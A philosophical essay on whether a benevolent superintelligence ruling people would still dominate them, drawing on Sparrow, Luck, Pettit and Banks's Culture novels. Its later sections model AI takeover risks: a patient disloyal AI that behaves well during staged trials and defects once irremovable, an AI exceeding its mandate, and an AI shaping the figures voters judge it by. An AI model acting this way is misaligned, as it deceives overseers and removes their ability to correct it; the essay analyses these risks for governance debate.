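In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that computers might one day keep people as pets "if we're lucky". Many people who worry about superintelligence have since asked how to make sure it is friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that friendliness would not be enough, because the pets of kind owners are still pets. He considers three ways a friendly AI might avoid being a master.

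A benevolent superintelligence might interfere with people only when this was in their interests. A benevolent dictator does the same, yet Sparrow says he is still a dictator. Pettit says that power is not arbitrary if it has to respect people's interests, but the dictator serves them only because he chooses to, and people could not resist him if he stopped.

The AI might also ask people what they want and then carry it out, like a civil service. Sparrow partly agrees with this idea, because AI can be a useful tool for pursuing goals people have set. But he thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". Rulers must give reasons that citizens accept, and citizens must be able to stop them if the reasons are not good enough, in the last resort by overthrowing them. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power.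 If so, people would be unable to stop it even if it consulted them every day. Ruth similarly lacks control over her household robot when it lets her use the off switch only because it has calculated that this is best for her.

Finally, engineers might build the AI so that it never wanted to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case strains republican ideas about freedom, but argues that people would still depend on what the AI wanted, because it could harm them if it wanted to. To keep their freedom, they would need an AI that *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with fixed desires would be a genuine agent. Fixing its desires would also be risky, because the machine's idea of people's interests might differ from their own.

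The doubt about whether the machine is an agent may help those who defend its rule. Domination requires someone's will, which is why the weather can ruin Ruth's plans without dominating her. If a machine with fixed desires is not an agent, it may be more like the weather than a master. But the engineers who fixed its desires would have decided how everyone else should live, so Ruth could complain about them instead.

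Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test". Free citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, even if one is much richer. Sparrow thinks people would try to please a superintelligence as dogs try to please their owners, in case it stopped treating them well. He concludes that if AI research might produce a superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do the research at all. He allows that in some circumstances people might be right to agree to become its pets, but calls that prospect a threat rather than a promise.

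Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that institutional reform, the usual remedy for domination, fails when the domination comes from a gap in ability. Legislators can change a central bank's mandate, but a legal power to overrule an AI is useless if people would have to outwit the AI to use it. Rost thinks Pettit's theory assumes that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, so it doesn't explain what contesting the decisions of a far superior mind would involve.

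### Would a good God be a master too?

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that a lot depends on whether Sparrow is right about the best case. People board planes despite the risk of a crash because the best case is a safe arrival. If the best case were a hijacking after which everyone got home safely, they would stay on the ground without asking about the odds. Some people think the best case with AI is good. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, said in 2015 that people would want to be "the family pet". Luck sets out Sparrow's argument roughly like this:

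1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. A friendly superintelligence would be able to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, and so would dominate them.
4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God as the philosopher Richard Swinburne describes him, a being who is all-powerful, all-knowing and free from irrational influences. Such a being would know which action was best and always do it, so it would be perfectly good. If the argument works, people should not want even this God to exist. Luck expects this to trouble anyone who wants God to exist, including nonbelievers.

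He looks for a difference between God and the AI that would block the conclusion, and tests four.

- God would interfere only for good reasons. But Sparrow has already said that good intentions don't prevent domination.
- God might consult people first. But they could not overthrow God if they disagreed.
- God is unable to want anything immoral or irrational. Most people still think of God as an agent, so Luck infers that a machine unable to want to be unfriendly might be one too.
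- People can't look God in the eye as an equal, any more than they could a superintelligence.

Since none of these separates the two cases, Luck questions the first premise. He imagines a future in which a friendly AI can't act against humanity's interests. People live in luxury on its inventions, grow corrupt, and then destroy or enslave every other civilisation that might threaten them. In a second version, the AI can act against their interests, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the AI dominates people in it. He concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", which means having as much freedom as is compatible with someone stepping in when it is right.

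Luck uses family life to support his claim that domination is sometimes permissible, though he doesn't claim that adults are like children. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents need some power to dominate their children in order to bring them up, because removing it would deprive children of care and intimacy that matter more than freedom from domination. Luck also thinks the AI should often hold back. For example, it should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly.

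The comparison with God is less awkward for Sparrow than Luck suggests. Some people do object to the idea of being ruled by God. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, an atheist, wrote that he hoped there was no God and didn't want the universe to be like that. The cases also differ, because nobody has to decide whether to create God or hand God power that people now hold. Someone might be glad to learn that a perfectly good being had always ruled the universe and still refuse to help a company build one.

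In Luck's story about the aliens, the AI stops people from killing others, which even Mill would have allowed. The story may be a good reason to want a power that can prevent atrocities, but it is no reason to want one that decides where Ruth lives because it knows what would suit her. Luck himself also isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have this power.

### The Culture

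Iain Banks's Culture novels describe in detail what life under such rule might be like. In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks says the Culture has about thirty trillion people, who live for three or four centuries without hunger, disease or compulsory work. Most live on vast artificial habitats, usually run by superintelligent AIs called Minds. Minds also run the starships, where Banks describes humans' status as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

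It isn't obvious who rules. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, an essay in The New Atlantis, says that the Minds hold all the power. But Banks describes constant referendums, in which anyone can propose a question and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. Before one war, ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight, and those that voted against declared themselves neutral. Machines usually carry out the results, though, so the power of these votes depends on what would happen if a Mind refused. Banks says that on starships even the most arrogant Minds "at least pretend to listen" to their guests.

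In a 2026 comment thread on the newsletter thezvi, one reader objected that a pet can have a good life but can also be abused or neutered. Another replied that the objection just rejected the premise that the Minds are benevolent. The second reader thought people found it hard to accept a story about truly good beings, and had to invent some hidden wrongdoing before they could discuss it.

The objector pointed to the novels. A Mind called Grey Area reads people's thoughts without permission, which breaks one of the Minds' strongest taboos, and the others punish it with little more than an insulting nickname. A group of Minds also tries to provoke a war with a cruel civilisation called the Affront so that the Culture can conquer and reform it. Banks's essay also gives the objector some support. Existing AIs design new ones to want to live, have experiences and understand things, and his list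 of these desires doesn't mention human welfare. A few turn out to have personality problems and must choose between redesign, a smaller role and a restricted form of exile.

But the objector's main argument is that people would lose control permanently, while "benevolence may only be temporary". The objector accepts that the Minds are benevolent now and denies only that anyone can be sure they will remain so. People deciding whether to give up power couldn't be sure either, because they could see only how an AI had behaved so far. If the premise is that the Minds will be benevolent forever, the objector does reject it, as any sensible person would outside fiction.

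Banks told the science-fiction magazine Strange Horizons that the Culture had to be able to prove it was generally doing the right thing, even when it interfered in other societies without permission. Statistics showing good results would reassure a society that feared the Culture would harm it, but not one that thought the Culture had no right to interfere.

### If nothing could go wrong

Those two complaints are different, and one way to separate them is to suppose that the risk is zero. Imagine a proof, which everyone understands, that the AI governing Ruth's country will never turn against anyone or misjudge what is good for them. Let $g$ be how much better her life goes under the AI, $r$ the chance that it lets her down, and $L$ how bad that would be. As before, $f$ is the final value of the choices she no longer makes. Let $d$ be how bad it is in itself to depend on a power that nobody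 can check. She is better off under the AI if

$$g > rL + f + d$$

The proof makes $r$ zero, which removes the first drawback. In Ruth's case $f$ may be small too, because the AI lets her make most of her own choices. But $d$ stays the same even if the AI never makes a decision for her.

Ruth could test whether she cares about $d$ by comparing herself with a woman in another country who also runs a theatre and whose days go exactly like hers. The other woman can stage what she likes because the law protects her, and she and her fellow citizens control the law, while Ruth can do so because the AI lets her. If Ruth would rather be the other woman, she cares about her status as well as her safety. Her dependence may also be bad for her, but that, like the value of control, depends on what makes a life go well.

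Some of Sparrow's complaints no longer apply in this test. If Ruth knew that the AI would never punish her, she would have no reason to flatter it.

The status objection may also be too broad. Ruth's neighbours could break into her flat and enslave her if enough of them wanted to, and the police could join in. If their ability to do this makes her unfree, everyone is always unfree. *Preserving Republican Freedom*, which defends the theory, accepts that nothing can fully block interference by someone with the power to interfere, and says that institutions should make non-domination as probable as possible. That is sensible, but if probability matters, an AI that is certain never to interfere looks much less like a master. A republican could reply that nobody keeps the AI in check the way Ruth and her neighbours check one another.

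The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans give too large a role to freedom as non-domination. According to Icardi's *Relations of Inferiority*, Kolodny objects to social hierarchy itself, but only when nothing tempers it. A pupil has no complaint about being below her teacher if this is limited to lessons. Ruth is inferior to the pilot for an afternoon, but she would be inferior to the AI permanently and in everything, so Kolodny's view might condemn this even if Pettit's theory of freedom is wrong. But inferiority to a machine may not be the same kind of injury. An aristocrat who expects Ruth to bow insults her because he is really her equal. The AI is not her equal, so it may not insult her by being above her.

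The reader who gave freedom no value would accept rule by a risk-free AI, and Luck probably would too if it interfered only for the right reasons. Sparrow and Pettit would still call it domination. So might Hershovitz, who thought that making decisions together can matter more than making them well. A commenter in the thread suggested that the answer also depends on how much power someone has now, because people who have always been "employees" care little whether their bosses are human, as long as they live well. Someone living under a brutal dictator would certainly lose less status than Ruth. But dictators die and people sometimes overthrow them, whereas this AI would rule the dictator's subjects and their descendants permanently.

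### A right to leave

Another reader in the thread noted that people are free to leave the Culture, and that some do. In Banks's account, they lose access to its technology, and the Culture supervises their move to another civilisation and may interfere afterwards, but they do have somewhere to go. If the AI governed the whole Earth, Ruth would have nowhere to go, like Hume's man on the ship.

If Ruth did have somewhere to go, a right to leave would protect her from an AI that was merely unsuitable for her. It would protect her much less if the AI turned bad, because she would then need an AI that had stopped caring about her to let her out. The right also doesn't answer the status objection. As *Digital Domination* quotes him, Pettit thinks freedom requires open doors and also "that there be no doorkeeper who can close a door". Ruth would need a right to leave that someone else could enforce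 against the AI.

### Rival powers

The thread's main objector thought that only other Minds could control a Mind. Rost similarly suggests that any workable arrangement would need several AIs to check one another. Suppose five AIs share power, and each has a 10% chance of turning bad at some point. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five do is one in 100,000. But if engineers built them in similar ways, one flaw might affect them all. With a chance $c$ of a shared flaw, and a chance $q$ that each of $k$ AIs fails for its own reasons, the chance that all of them fail is

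$$c + (1 - c)\,q^k$$

If $c$ is 2%, the chance that all five AIs go bad is just over 2%, and adding more AIs can't bring it below 2%. Even when some of them stay good, they have to be willing to act, unlike the other Minds, which disapproved of Grey Area but didn't stop it.

Rival AIs can therefore reduce the risk, but they don't obviously improve Ruth's status, since a dog is still a pet even if its owner fears the animal inspectors. Ruth also relies on police and judges who are much more powerful than she is, but she can vote on the laws they enforce. Her position would be better if people could order one AI to investigate another and it had to obey. But they would then need a way to make it obey, which is the original problem.

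### Handing over in stages

A more cautious plan is to hand over power gradually. The AI might run the water supply for ten years, then the hospitals, then the courts, with a vote at each stage on whether to continue. This would be much safer than handing over everything at once, because many faults would show up while people could still correct them.

It would not reveal an AI that was waiting. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the AI is loyal, a 15% chance that it is disloyal and careless, and a 5% chance that it is disloyal and patient. The careless kind gives itself away during the trial, while the patient kind behaves perfectly until nobody can remove it. After a faultless trial, the chance that the AI is disloyal has fallen from 20% to

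$$\frac{0.05}{0.80 + 0.05} \approx 5.9\%$$

Another faultless trial would leave it at 5.9%. The trials test how the AI behaves while people can remove it, but the last stage depends on how it behaves once they can't.

As long as the votes are real, people can still take the power back, so the status objection has much less force. Rost examines a plan to give the AI a limited mandate that needs regular reauthorisation, and doubts that the limits would last. Legislatures would give the AI more to do because it had done well. In a crisis it might exceed its mandate, and people would approve afterwards because its actions had worked. Since most problems are connected, an AI in charge of hospitals would soon have good reasons to manage traffic and food as well. Even if each step were democratic, the country could end up ruled by an AI it had never voted to make its ruler. The AI might also be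 able to influence the figures that voters used to judge it.

The plan answers both objections best if people let the AI run almost everything but always keep enough skill and equipment to manage without it. This would be expensive, and it would look wasteful every year that nothing went wrong.

### Consenting for other people

Suppose the country holds a referendum on taking the last step, and 90% vote yes. The losers of an ordinary election have a reason to accept the result, because they can campaign and may win next time. The losers of this referendum would not get another chance. If Mill was wrong about selling oneself into slavery, the 90% can give up their own power, but it is hard to see how their votes could give up Ruth's. Rost mentions the view that nobody should develop superintelligence without the consent of humanity as a whole. If that means every person must consent, it amounts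 to a ban, because even if 99.9% of eight billion people agreed, eight million would not.

A defender could reply that refusing also imposes something on people. If the AI could cure Martin and a minority vetoed it, he would die as a result. This is a serious objection to requiring unanimity, but a weaker argument for a permanent handover, since the country could ask for the cure and keep the power to remove the AI.

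People who are not yet born can't vote at all. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children, who are born free. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belonged to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that about half the adults alive at any time would be dead within 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years unless the living renewed it. People live longer now. If everyone lived to 80 and could vote from 18, then after 31 years half the adults would have been too young to vote in Ruth's referendum, and after 62 years all of them would have been.

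Madison replied that laws that kept expiring would make government unstable, and that the living owe something to the dead for the improvements they inherit. He also thought people could agree to existing laws tacitly, by leaving them in force. But tacit agreement means something only if people could have changed the law. Every generation makes choices for the next, and many, such as building a city or burning coal, are hard to undo. But a generation that hands power to an AI for good makes that choice for all its descendants. If it refuses, its children can still hand over power later, although some people whom the AI could have saved will have died in the meantime.

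Suppose Nina has a daughter a year after the referendum. The girl grows up healthy and happy under the AI, and at 18 she may be sincerely glad that her mother's generation voted yes. If she isn't, she will have no way to change the decision. Holding Jefferson's vote every 19 years would give her a say only if the AI had to give up power when it lost.
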